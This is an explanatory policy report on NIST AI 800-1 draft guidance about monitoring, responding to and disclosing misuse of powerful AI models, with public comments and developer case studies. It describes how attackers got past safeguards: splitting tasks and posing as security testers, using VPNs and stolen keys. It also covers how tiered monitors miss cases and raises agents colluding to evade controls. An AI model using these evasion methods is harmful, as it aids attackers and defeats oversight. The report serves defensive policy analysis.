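# How NIST AI 800-1 Asks AI Developers to Report and Respond to Misuse After Release

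## What do the drafts ask developers to do about misuse after release?

NIST AI 800-1 is a draft set of voluntary US government guidelines on how companies that build powerful AI models should manage the risk that people will deliberately use those models to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote them. NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that publishes measurement standards and technical guidance, and it does not regulate AI companies. The two public drafts, from July 2024 and January 2025, both follow a model from before its training to after its release. This section covers misuse after release.

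The guidance began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for testing AI models and managing their dangers, and NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) presents the second draft as a response. The instruction was aimed at AI developers, especially those who build "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous use.

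The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers intentional harm but not accidents. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery of children, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The guidelines apply only to marginal risk, meaning whatever a model adds to the dangers that already exist, which is little if the model only repeats what a search engine would return.

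The Institute wrote mainly for the company that first develops a model, because that company knows the model best and controls how others first get access to it. The Institute also gives a short list of roles for cloud providers, sites that host models, app stores and others, and it refers hosting sites and app stores to the monitoring and reporting advice it gives developers.

The drafts divide their advice into objectives, practices, and recommendations. An *objective* is an outcome to aim for, a *practice* is a way to reach it, and a *recommendation* is a detail of how to carry out the practice. Each practice also has a list of *documentation*, which is evidence a developer could keep or share to show that it did the work. Developers may substitute other practices if they can explain why theirs work at least as well. The seven objectives are to (1) identify potential misuse risk, (2) plan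 to manage it, (3) protect the model from unauthorized access where necessary, (4) measure the misuse risk of deployments, (5) mitigate that risk before deploying, (6) monitor and respond to misuse, and (7) disclose how the organization manages misuse risk. Most of the advice about released models is in the sixth objective and in Practice 7.3, which covers reporting incidents to others.

### Where the document stands

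NIST announced the first draft on July 26, 2024 and took comments until September 9, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's January 15, 2025 announcement of the second draft.

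Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction that led to the draft. NIST did not withdraw the draft. It updated the announcement on February 4 and still invited comments until March 15, 2025. NIST probably kept its authority to finish the draft, because its request for comments also cites the statute on the agency's functions as a legal basis.

There seems to be no final version of NIST AI 800-1. A web search on December 6, 2026 returned only the two drafts. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still calls the guide a draft and describes it as a current initiative as of August 2025. This update is weak evidence, because it also treats the comment period as still open.

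The Institute has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the newest name on October 12, 2026, and later that month FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed". In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press reporter found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The second draft is currently the latest version of the guidelines, and it's unclear who would complete them or whether anyone intends to.

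### Objective 6: monitoring and response

The sixth objective is to learn how people use a model, so that the developer can adapt to new risks and make better decisions about later releases. Under an earlier practice, the developer should already have a plan before release for monitoring real-world misuse and adjusting its approach in response. Objective 6 has five practices.

In **Practice 6.1**, on monitoring, the Institute recommends that developers watch for misuse on each *distribution channel*, meaning any route by which a model reaches users. These channels can include the developer's own programming interface (API), a cloud provider's API, and a site where people download the model's weights (its trained parameters). The Institute also recommends that developers ask those who run the other channels to monitor for misuse and share information about what they do.

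The Institute suggests detecting misuse in tiers, with automated software flagging suspicious usage and a person then checking the flagged cases. This saves staff time and lets the developer cover more traffic. The Institute also expects it to improve privacy, presumably because employees then read only a small share of what users write. Developers should test the system periodically, including by red-teaming, in which a team acts as attackers and tries to evade detection. They should also work with outside parties, including researchers, cloud companies and law enforcement, to track misuse discovered elsewhere.

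An appendix on cyberattacks gives more concrete suggestions. A request for help with a phishing email can look just like a request for help with an ordinary business email, so the Institute suggests that developers who offer a model through an API require user accounts and look at patterns of use over longer periods. It also suggests that developers read forums, news reports and security advisories for signs of misuse, however they released the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement, and the developer may not see any of that use.

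The documentation for Practice 6.1 summarizes the monitoring on each channel and how the developer judges whether the monitoring works. A developer could complete this summary without giving any figure for how much misuse it had found.

Practice 6.2, on response, asks developers to contain an incident once they find it, limit the damage and recover. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for what, and planning for plausible kinds of misuse that have not happened yet. It also recommends planning how each case will inform later development and release decisions, especially where developers may be unable to reduce access to the model, for instance because its weights are public. Developers might also hold drills for urgent, safety-critical scenarios if the risk of the deployment justifies them.

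Another appendix, a table of example safeguards, lists possible responses to misuse. The developer can block or alter dangerous requests and answers, restrict the user or organization behind them, roll the model back to a previous version, or stop offering it if the risk is extreme enough.

The Institute asks for documentation that summarizes the response process and people's roles in it. This is less detailed than an actual response plan. The practice doesn't include severity levels, target times, an order of steps or a point at which the developer should tell anyone outside the company. Practice 7.3 only partly fills that last gap.

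Employees, contractors and members of the public will sometimes know about problems that monitoring misses. In Practice 6.3, on channels for reporting, the Institute therefore recommends policies that protect and reward individuals who report problems related to misuse. It also recommends a formal process for ruling on these concerns "in a timely fashion", but does not specify a number of days. Where appropriate, developers should also tell employees and contractors clearly about the problems that come up.

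The guidance asks developers to produce two pieces of documentation. The first summarizes the organization's policies on internal and external reporting. The second, for internal use only, records possible weaknesses in the developer's evaluations and safeguards, possible deficiencies in its risk management, and any errors it has detected in its own disclosures about misuse risk. If the developer keeps this record honestly, it would contain much of what an outside investigator would want to see after a serious incident, but the guidance gives outsiders no way to access it.

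**Practice 6.4** covers safe harbor for researchers outside the company, who often find what the Institute calls *model flaws*, weaknesses in a model or its safeguards that could lead to misuse. Looking for these flaws resembles misuse. Someone testing whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen has to ask it, and the monitoring in Practice 6.1 may well flag the account.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers publish two policies. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* sets out how people should report flaws to the developer and to the public, and how the developer will respond. A *safe harbor policy* is a promise not to take legal action against external safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. Developers might also give vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer safeguards, for testing after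 release.

The protection depends a good deal on the first policy, which the developer writes. If that policy requires researchers to wait a year before publishing, a researcher who publishes after six months loses the safe harbor. The Institute sets no limits on what the developer may require in it. The documentation consists of both policies, a summary of the commitment not to take legal action, and a description of how vetted researchers get special access.

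In Practice 6.5, NIST recommends that developers offer bounties to researchers who find model flaws and disclose them under the policy from Practice 6.4, much as software companies have long paid outsiders for finding security bugs. It suggests borrowing norms from existing bug bounty programs, but gives no advice on the size of payments or on which flaws should qualify. It also asks developers to document the terms of the bounties and the process for submitting a flaw.

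### Practice 7.3: telling others

In Practice 7.3, part of the objective on disclosure, the Institute asks developers to disclose incidents of misuse after weighing the benefits and risks of releasing the information. It recommends that they "define the category of misuse events to report", gather verified reports in a standard format that others also use, and share those reports with relevant third parties, "such as AI incident databases and other model developers". An incident database catalogues cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, so that others can learn from them. In its notes, the Institute cites a paper on one of these, the AI Incident Database, and gives another, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as an example of a suitable format.

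The documentation describes the developer's reporting process and should include at least one example of a type of incident the developer might report and who would receive the report. The Institute does not ask for a list or count of incidents.

Practice 7.3, like Practices 6.3 to 6.5, is about reports. In Practices 6.3 to 6.5, employees, users and researchers tell the developer what they know, and the developer can then fix something. In Practice 7.3, the developer shares information with people who could not otherwise have known it. A company could excel at handling the reports it receives, with a generous bounty program and a reply to every researcher within a day, and still never tell anyone else that a criminal group had spent three months using its model to write malware.

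Practice 7.3 covers only incidents of misuse, while the reports developers receive can also describe flaws that nobody has exploited yet. So if a researcher finds a way around one model's safeguards and the same method works on a competitor's model, Practice 7.3 does not ask the first developer to warn the competitor. Whether the competitor hears about it depends on the first developer's disclosure policy.

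Outgoing reports also help other developers follow Practice 1.1, in which the Institute tells them to forecast a planned model's dangers by looking at similar models already in use, and to collect information on how often people misuse those models. Many of these models will belong to other companies, which usually have the best view of how their own models are misused. The forecast is therefore limited by what those companies choose to report.

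### What the developer decides

Suppose a developer's software flags an account whose user has been asking how to produce a toxin. An employee reads the conversations, concludes that the user meant harm, and closes the account. The model refused most of the questions but answered a few. Should the developer report this under Practice 7.3?

The guidance leaves each developer to define which events to report, including whether failed attempts or partial successes count and how severe the harm must be. Its glossary has entries for "misuse risk" and "model flaws", but none for "incident". Two companies could follow the practice faithfully and report very different things, which would make their numbers hard to compare even in a common format.

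The developer also decides when to send a report. The Institute sets no deadline, not even a loose one such as "promptly". Developers send out only verified reports, but the Institute does not define verification, so a company that investigates slowly will also report slowly while still following the text.

The Institute gives slightly more detail about recipients, but the two it names are only examples, and neither is a government body. Law enforcement appears in Practice 6.1 as a partner in tracking incidents, and in a passage on what members of the public can do if they observe misuse, but Practice 7.3 does not mention it. NIST isn't listed as a recipient either. A developer may still go to the authorities, and hopefully would in the toxin case.

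There is a reason for some of this looseness: a detailed account of how somebody nearly made a weapon could help the next person to try. In the appendix on chemical and biological risks, the Institute suggests that information about specific pathogens or steps in an attack may be suitable only for a limited group. In the cyber appendix, it similarly advises developers to publish what they can about misuse they have identified and to share the more sensitive parts with smaller, trusted groups. This is a good argument for discretion over how much detail to share and with whom, but a much weaker one for leaving out a deadline, since a developer could tell a small trusted group quickly.

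## What did public comments ask for, and what changed?

The Institute held two rounds of public comment, one on each draft. Commenters focused mostly on what happens before release, such as how to test a model and how much risk to accept. They often wrote only a few paragraphs on monitoring, response and reporting. Some wanted far more guidance for developers on what to do once somebody misuses a model. Others thought the Institute already expected things that nobody yet knew how to do, or that other companies were better placed to do.

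The second view came mainly from two groups whose members include AI companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote on behalf of nearly 400 companies, including AI developers and deployers, in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, also commented in the first round.

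It's hard to tell how much any one comment mattered. NIST credited outside feedback for improvements in general and listed five main updates. Two of them concern released models, adding more help for developers of open models and more material for other companies in the supply chain. NIST did not tie any specific change in Objective 6 or Practice 7.3 to a comment. Where a change matches a request, NIST staff may have already had the same idea or heard it from another of the 70-odd respondents.

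### The two drafts compared

The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept the same five practices under Objective 6 when it revised the draft, but reworded them all. The main differences are in these practices and Practice 7.3.

| Practice | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1, monitoring | Monitor channels "where possible" | Make and carry out a monitoring plan suited to how the model is deployed |
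| | Assess detection systems continually | Assess them periodically |
| | Ask other distribution channels to share information regularly | Ask them to share information |
| | No recommendation on tracking incidents jointly | Track incidents with other companies, researchers and law enforcement |
| 6.2, response | Plan responses such as restricting access or strengthening safeguards | Plan responses such as strengthening safeguards or adding new ones |
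| | Consider drills | Consider drills if the deployment is risky enough |
| 6.3, channels for reporting | Rule on concerns from employees and contractors | Rule on concerns from the public too, and keep an internal record of weaknesses |
| 6.4, safe harbor | Document the promise not to sue | Document the disclosure and safe harbor policies as well |
| 6.5, bounties | No model for the program | Consider the norms of existing bug bounty programs |
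| 7.3, telling others | Report "incidents and hazards" to incident databases | Report "misuse incidents" to databases and other developers |
| | Use a machine-readable format | Use a standardized format |

The second draft gives roles to more people but makes several of the developer's own tasks less demanding. For example, a company that tests its detection system once a year could reasonably claim to test it periodically, but not continually.

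The second draft no longer gives restricting access as an example in Practice 6.2, though an appendix still lists reducing access as a possible response to misuse. In that appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute raised the threshold for rolling back or withdrawing a model from "significant" misuse risk in the first draft to "sufficiently extreme" risk in the second. Restricting access is an odd example to drop from a practice on response, because it is probably the quickest thing a developer can do in an emergency, while new safeguards take time to build and test.

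### Should response have its own objective?

The most direct request for more detail on responding to misuse came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Commenting on the first draft, IAPS recommended splitting Objective 6 into one objective for collecting information about misuse and another for responding to it. It outlined the second under the title "Respond to post-deployment misuse risks and incidents". The split was part of a proposal to reorder the whole guidance by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. IAPS researchers had already published a response framework, which the first draft cited.

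The Institute did not adopt the split. Response is still one of five practices and still has four recommendations. All four are about preparing for incidents or learning from them, and none describes what to do during one.

Adding another objective wouldn't have fixed this by itself, and the Institute could have put the same detail into Practice 6.2. But IAPS had a good point, because a company can be good at monitoring and still respond badly. Monitoring largely means picking out a few suspicious users among many, while response depends on who has the authority to act and how fast they can do it.

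SIIA, by contrast, argued that technical guidance and formal standards for meeting the objectives did not yet exist, and asked the Institute to label practices that lacked such guidance "aspirational". In a later article, Abbate and Lekas, who wrote SIIA's submission, also asked for a clear distinction between what developers could already reasonably do and what depended on future research.

The labels matter to SIIA because legislators borrow from NIST. SIIA gave Colorado's AI law as an example, and warned that a regulator might one day require companies to follow individual practices, however hard they are to carry out. The Institute did a small part of what SIIA asked. In a footnote to the second draft, it acknowledges that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that in those cases the practices may only help developers make progress. It didn't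 label individual practices, so a developer still can't tell which parts of Objective 6 the Institute considers proven.

NIST and CAISI have since planned a separate workstream on responding to AI misuse and malfunctions, which may cover some of what IAPS wanted.

### Who should do the monitoring?

SIIA used Objective 6 as an example of why the Institute should address the whole supply chain. It argued that responsibility for an open model extends to those who deploy and use it, and that guidance aimed only at the original developer would create unrealistic expectations.

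The AI Alliance objected more strongly. It read Objectives 5 and 6 as recommending that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behavior after release. The Alliance argued that this was "inconsistent with the very nature" of open models, because much of their value comes from the lack of central control, and that it would involve developers in the operations of independent businesses. This reading was somewhat harsh, since the Institute had asked for monitoring only "where possible" and had included a separate recommendation for open-weight models, although it later removed that recommendation.

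For Objective 6, the Alliance also proposed that developers of open models set up ways for people to send feedback on problematic outputs, such as content about crime or regulated substances. It wanted them to run bug bounty or similar reporting programs and commit to fixing problems as they come up. Practice 6.5 already covered bounties. The feedback proposal has a counterpart in the second draft, where the Institute suggests that developers of models with available weights keep a feedback mechanism to learn of misuse. The Institute adds that they should work with hosting platforms against versions of a model distributed to increase misuse.

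The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. This claim is plausible for open models and the supply chain, which NIST listed among its main updates. The second draft has a new section on the roles of other companies, and Practice 6.1 now includes working with some of them. NIST also dropped "restricting access" from Practice 6.2, which fits the Alliance's complaint, though NIST has not given a reason for the change.

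Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, also wanted more attention to companies that build on someone else's model. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommended that the original developers plan for misuse of these downstream applications and consider extending to downstream developers the protections they give people who report problems. They also wanted two-way channels for sharing incident reports. The Institute added none of these edits as written. It pointed downstream developers to Objective 6 to apply themselves, which is closer to what SIIA and the AI Alliance wanted.

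### Wider monitoring and user privacy

Several commenters thought developers should watch for more than suspicious conversations, mainly because of AI agents, which can pursue complex goals with little human instruction. An agent's messages may look harmless while its actions do damage, and a group of agents might each carry out an innocent-looking part of an attack. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggested that developers monitor an agent's effects on its surroundings. This might require them to work with companies that handle the agent's payments or give it access to a robotic laboratory, and to combine information from several monitoring systems. Schuett and colleagues also proposed that agents identify themselves to the people and software they deal with, so that others could tell which agent had done what.

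The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly warned that misuse could cascade through networks of agents. The Institute added nothing about agents to Objective 6.

The subject came up again in the second round of comments. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked the drafters in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, like a disloyal employee. A capable agent might drift from its intended task, or even collude with other agents to get around controls. IST thought the topic might fit best under Objective 6. The concern is serious, but it fits awkwardly in guidance about people who deliberately misuse models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepted the focus on misuse in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and asked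 NIST for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control.

Privacy groups worried about how much developers would see. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), EPIC objected to a "light-touch approach to consumer privacy", particularly a passage in which the Institute accepted that some safeguards might reduce privacy. EPIC wanted references to privacy in all seven objectives, but it suggested no edit for Objective 6. Its argument was mostly about personal data in training sets, which attackers can sometimes extract from a finished model. The Institute kept the disputed passage almost word for word.

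The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, supported monitoring after release in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). But it argued that monitoring does not justify giving developers indiscriminate access to what users write, which can be highly sensitive. CDT wanted the Institute to encourage techniques that show developers only anonymized, aggregated information. It cited Clio, a system for studying how people use AI without exposing individual conversations, as an example.

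In both drafts, the Institute tells developers to monitor while maintaining users' privacy, but apart from tiered detection it barely explains how. The aggregated monitoring CDT suggested would help a developer spot trends, such as more users asking for phishing emails, but it would help less with response. A developer has to know which account to close, and somebody should probably read the conversation first to avoid banning a user who is, for example, writing a novel. Reading a few flagged conversations is not the indiscriminate access that CDT opposed, so tiered detection and aggregated monitoring could work together.

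GovAI's proposal for agents is harder to reconcile with privacy. A record that combines someone's conversations with their payments and laboratory orders would reveal a lot about an innocent user. Schuett and colleagues suggested no limits on who could see it or how long developers could keep it.

### Checking whether the safeguards work

IST praised Objective 6 but wanted a sixth practice, on measuring how well the other five work. Its proposed Practice 6.6 would have developers study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed at first, and why some mitigations failed. They would then update their methods, document what they learned and share it with others in the supply chain.

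Part of IST's proposal resembles an explanation the Institute cut after the first draft, that continual assessment should provide "evidence that misuse is not going undetected". IST's version goes further because it covers the response as well as detection, and draws on real cases as well as tests. But IST did not specify what the documentation should contain, so a company could share a few general lessons and leave out how often its monitoring had failed.

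In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote very little about Objectives 6 and 7, but it asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce biological risks. It suggested adding groups to existing studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and giving each group a version of the model with different safeguards. If the groups performed equally well, the safeguards probably had little effect. A test like this could also help a developer choose a fix after an incident, although it would be too slow to use during one.

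### What to report, and to whom

The Center for AI Policy asked that companies commit not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. Of the requests in the comments, this one most clearly matches a gap in the second draft, in Practice 6.3. The Institute already recommends policies that "protect and reward" people who report problems, but employees could rely more easily on a specific promise not to retaliate.

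Commenters also wanted developers to tell others about more kinds of events. Schuett and colleagues recommended including near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, other developers could learn from a user's attempt to get help making a toxin, even if the model refused. They also recommended that developers distinguish safety incidents from security incidents in their reports, because the two tend to need different treatment.

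The Institute did neither, and it dropped the word "hazards" from the title of Practice 7.3, whose recommendations had only ever covered misuse. It could instead have matched the recommendations to the title by adding hazards to them. In the second round, the Center for AI Policy again asked for a broader scope, with reports of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. The theft of a model's weights would presumably count, even if nobody had yet used them to cause harm.

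The Center for Data Innovation asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. Practice 7.3 already included a recommendation that developers send reports to incident databases, so the Center may have wanted a dedicated system for receiving them. The Institute added other developers as recipients but did not set up or propose a new system.

GovAI's researchers also wanted developers to report some information directly to the government, mainly before release. If a new model would make criminals much better at hacking, for example, officials could put more resources into cybersecurity in advance. At a minimum, they expected responsible developers to follow the notification rules in Executive Order 14110, which was then in force. The Institute did not add any government body to the recipients in Practice 7.3.

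Developers' groups were wary of disclosure. SIIA warned that some of the transparency advice in Objective 7 could expose companies to legal liability and so discourage them from releasing models. It also feared that details about risks and safeguards in the public transparency reports under Practice 7.1 would help attackers, a concern that applies less to a confidential report that one developer sends to another. The AI Alliance objected to Practice 7.3 on practical grounds, because developers of open models may not know about incidents and might have to search news stories and social media to find them. The Institute later suggested similar searches in its appendix on cyberattacks.

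The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported limiting some sensitive biological information to a small group, but pointed out that this puts a lot of dangerous material in one place. It asked the Institute to add that appropriate cybersecurity standards should apply to such information and any platform for sharing it. The same standards would be sensible for detailed misuse reports.

Two groups also questioned the documentation. CDT wrote that vague, high-level documents often fail to achieve their purpose, and asked the Institute to explain what each one is for. The Center for AI Policy asked which documents developers should share beyond their public transparency reports. The first draft was clearer on this point. In it, the Institute recommended sharing the documentation for every practice with people independent of the developer, who would be free to publicize any failings.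 In the second draft, the Institute suggests sharing with other developers, companies that deploy the model and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate", and no longer asks that any of them be independent.

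## Can developers do what the guidance asks?

Developers can do only part of what the guidance asks, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded in the second draft. Besides its footnote about objectives that developers may not fully achieve, it wrote that best practices for monitoring real-world misuse "remain in flux" and that following the guidance cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

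The problem is clearest in cybersecurity, where an attacker and the programmer who has to fix a piece of code may both ask a model to find its weak points. An attacker can also split a job into requests that are harmless until someone combines the results. The Institute acknowledged that developers may not be able to refuse all such requests without also refusing some honest ones. Watching an account for longer helps, but security researchers also probe systems for weaknesses, so their accounts may look suspicious too. The Institute reasonably suggested looking for more context in public sources and in reports from other people, but much of that context will only turn up after an attack.

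### What people find hard about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) catalogues the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in use. CAISI, as the Institute was then called, published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Its staff had held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, and had reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted what they heard and read into gaps, barriers and open questions.

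This is a good way to find out what people in the field struggle with, but it can't show how common or serious each problem is, and some entries are based on only one or two remarks. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, so the evidence may include little of the big developers' own experience. It also predates the misuse cases described below.

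Several of the problems in the catalogue concern misuse, though much of it is about whether systems work well. Attendees said it was unclear what to do once monitoring finds something odd, and Practice 6.2 also gives little detail on this. They said many organizations don't check whether people are breaking their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse imagery.

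Attendees also complained that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, that human reviewers add to the cost, and that qualified staff are hard to find. A large developer can presumably afford this, but a small one may not be able to. The Institute allows for that by saying that a developer's size and resources may affect how it carries out the practices.

Determining a user's intent is harder because more money won't solve the problem. Clio's creators acknowledged that the tool, which CDT held up as a privacy-preserving example, cannot establish intent definitively.

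Sharing information is difficult for other reasons. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found no central body to receive reports of serious flaws and few incentives for companies to publish what they know. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent. A developer that monitors its model well might therefore still be unable to give others the details they need.

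### An example of tiered detection

An example with invented numbers helps explain why the Institute suggests detecting misuse in tiers. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model each day, and 100 of them are malicious. The developer first runs an automated filter that takes little compute, catches 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second, more careful filter then checks the flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

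| Stage | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| What the first filter flags | 90 | about 10,000 |
| What the second filter leaves for a person to read | about 86 | about 100 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the first filter's alarms are real, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms across so many innocent conversations. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time staff. After the second filter, two people could check the remaining alarms, and almost half of the conversations they read would be malicious.

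Privacy also improves, because employees read about 100 innocent conversations a day instead of 10,000. That is still more than 36,000 a year, and software scans all 10 million conversations either way.

With this setup, the developer misses about 14 of the 100 malicious conversations, most of them at the first filter. It could make that filter more sensitive. If the filter caught 99% of the malicious conversations but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the developer would find eight or nine more cases a day, but its staff would read about 1,000 harmless conversations instead of 100. Whether the extra reading is justified depends on the harm. It probably isn't for phishing emails, but it may well be for help with a biological weapon.

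The most dangerous kinds of misuse are also likely to be the rarest, so reviewers would have to read more conversations to find each real case. If 10 conversations a day were malicious instead of 100, reviewers using the original filters would read about 13 for each real case.

The example favors the developer by assuming that the second filter makes different mistakes from the first and that someone knows there were 100 malicious conversations. A real developer sees only the 86 it confirmed and cannot directly count the other 14. Rao and colleagues list this as a barrier, since the correct labels for real-world data are often late, costly or unavailable. Red-teaming is a partial substitute, because the developer can plant its own malicious conversations and count how many the filters catch, but this only measures performance against attacks the testers thought of.

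### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that conversations pass through systems the developer or a partner can monitor. With an open-weight model, the developer may see none of the 10 million conversations and has no accounts to close. It also can't withdraw the model, because downloaded copies keep working after the weights are removed from a website. Users can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards.

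In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that sharing a model's weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and response. It still asked developers to consider other mechanisms for detecting "patterns of malicious behavior enabled by the model" when people could run the model independently. The Institute gave no examples of such mechanisms, and it isn't obvious what it had in mind.

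Without this line, the second draft has only the more modest suggestions in its appendices: setting up a feedback mechanism, working with hosting platforms, and watching forums, news and security advisories.

Dropping the line was defensible, since it asked developers to find something that the Institute itself could not name. But the replacements are weak. A feedback mechanism works only if somebody notices the misuse and reports it. A hosting platform can remove a model that someone has adapted to produce abuse imagery, but it can't see what people do with the copies they already have. Monitoring the news misses incidents that aren't covered, and a report about a phishing campaign often won't identify the model used to write the emails. Workshop attendees similarly complained that incident monitoring in general depends too much on press coverage.

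For an open model, then, the most important decision is whether to release the weights. Monitoring after release can still help the developer warn others and build a safer successor. The Institute's advice on later releases in Practice 6.2 suggests that it agrees.

### What developers have done in practice

Developers of closed models can more easily do what the guidance asks, and a few have published accounts of what they did. One of the best documented is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for most of the work and broken into a handful of its targets.

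Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers had claimed to work for legitimate security firms and had divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent. These tactics worked long enough to start the campaign, but Anthropic reported that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. That supports the Institute's advice to look at patterns of use over longer periods, since a filter that judged each request separately would probably have missed much of the campaign.

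Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Banning them one by one may have alerted the attackers, but leaving them open would have given the group more time inside its victims' systems. Anthropic also notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published a report on November 13, about two months after first noticing the activity. It said it had improved its detection software and was developing ways to spot such attacks earlier.

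This covers most of what the guidance asks for in detection, response and disclosure. Anthropic also went further than the examples in Practice 7.3 by telling victims and the authorities. But outsiders can check very little of its account. Anthropic didn't say when the attack began, so they can't tell how long its monitoring took to detect it, and it didn't say how quickly it notified the victims. The day after publication, it corrected a statement that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, when the actual rate was often several per second. An error that large in such a prominent report is a good reason to have someone outside the company verify these accounts.

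Other misuse is hard to spot because it looks like office work. Influence campaigns are hard to spot for the same reason, though they are not among the Institute's examples of harm. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve articles and write pitches to editors, and a request to polish an article doesn't reveal that its author is invented. The earliest article dates from July 2025, so the operation may have run for more than a year before the bans. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so readers can't check which articles came from the operation.

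The Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia. They appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI presumably learned unusually much about the campaign from these reports, and it can't count on having similar reports in future cases.

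Closing accounts doesn't necessarily keep people away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, an influence operation probably from Russia that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other AI models that generate video. Attackers can also use stolen access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack more organizations. Requiring user accounts helps less here, because the account belongs to a real customer.

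A single company may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who may use different AI models at different stages of their work. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into poorly protected devices. Multiple experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge for cyber defenders. Developers can get some of the missing information from outside, as Practice 6.1 recommends. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among its investigators' sources of leads.

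All these publications cover only misuse that a company caught and chose to disclose. Anthropic's 2026 report describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and considered notable and novel rather than typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only the bans with enough detail to study. A number like this is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much misuse went undetected, because it could reflect good monitoring or a lot of misuse. In the invented example, the public hears about some of the 86 cases that were caught and none of the 14 that were missed.

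The accounts show that at least two large developers of closed models can monitor for misuse and respond to it. A company that publishes no such account might do this just as well, or might not monitor for misuse at all.

### Safe harbors and bounties

Developers could follow Practices 6.4 and 6.5 without new scientific research. A developer's lawyers could probably write a safe harbor policy within weeks. It's unclear how many AI developers offer safe harbors or bounties. Rao and colleagues discuss the reporting of flaws but give no figures.

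The difficult part is judging good faith. The attackers in the espionage campaign said they were doing defensive security tests, which is also what an honest researcher would say. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into. So even a paid bounty is poor evidence that someone deserves a safe harbor.

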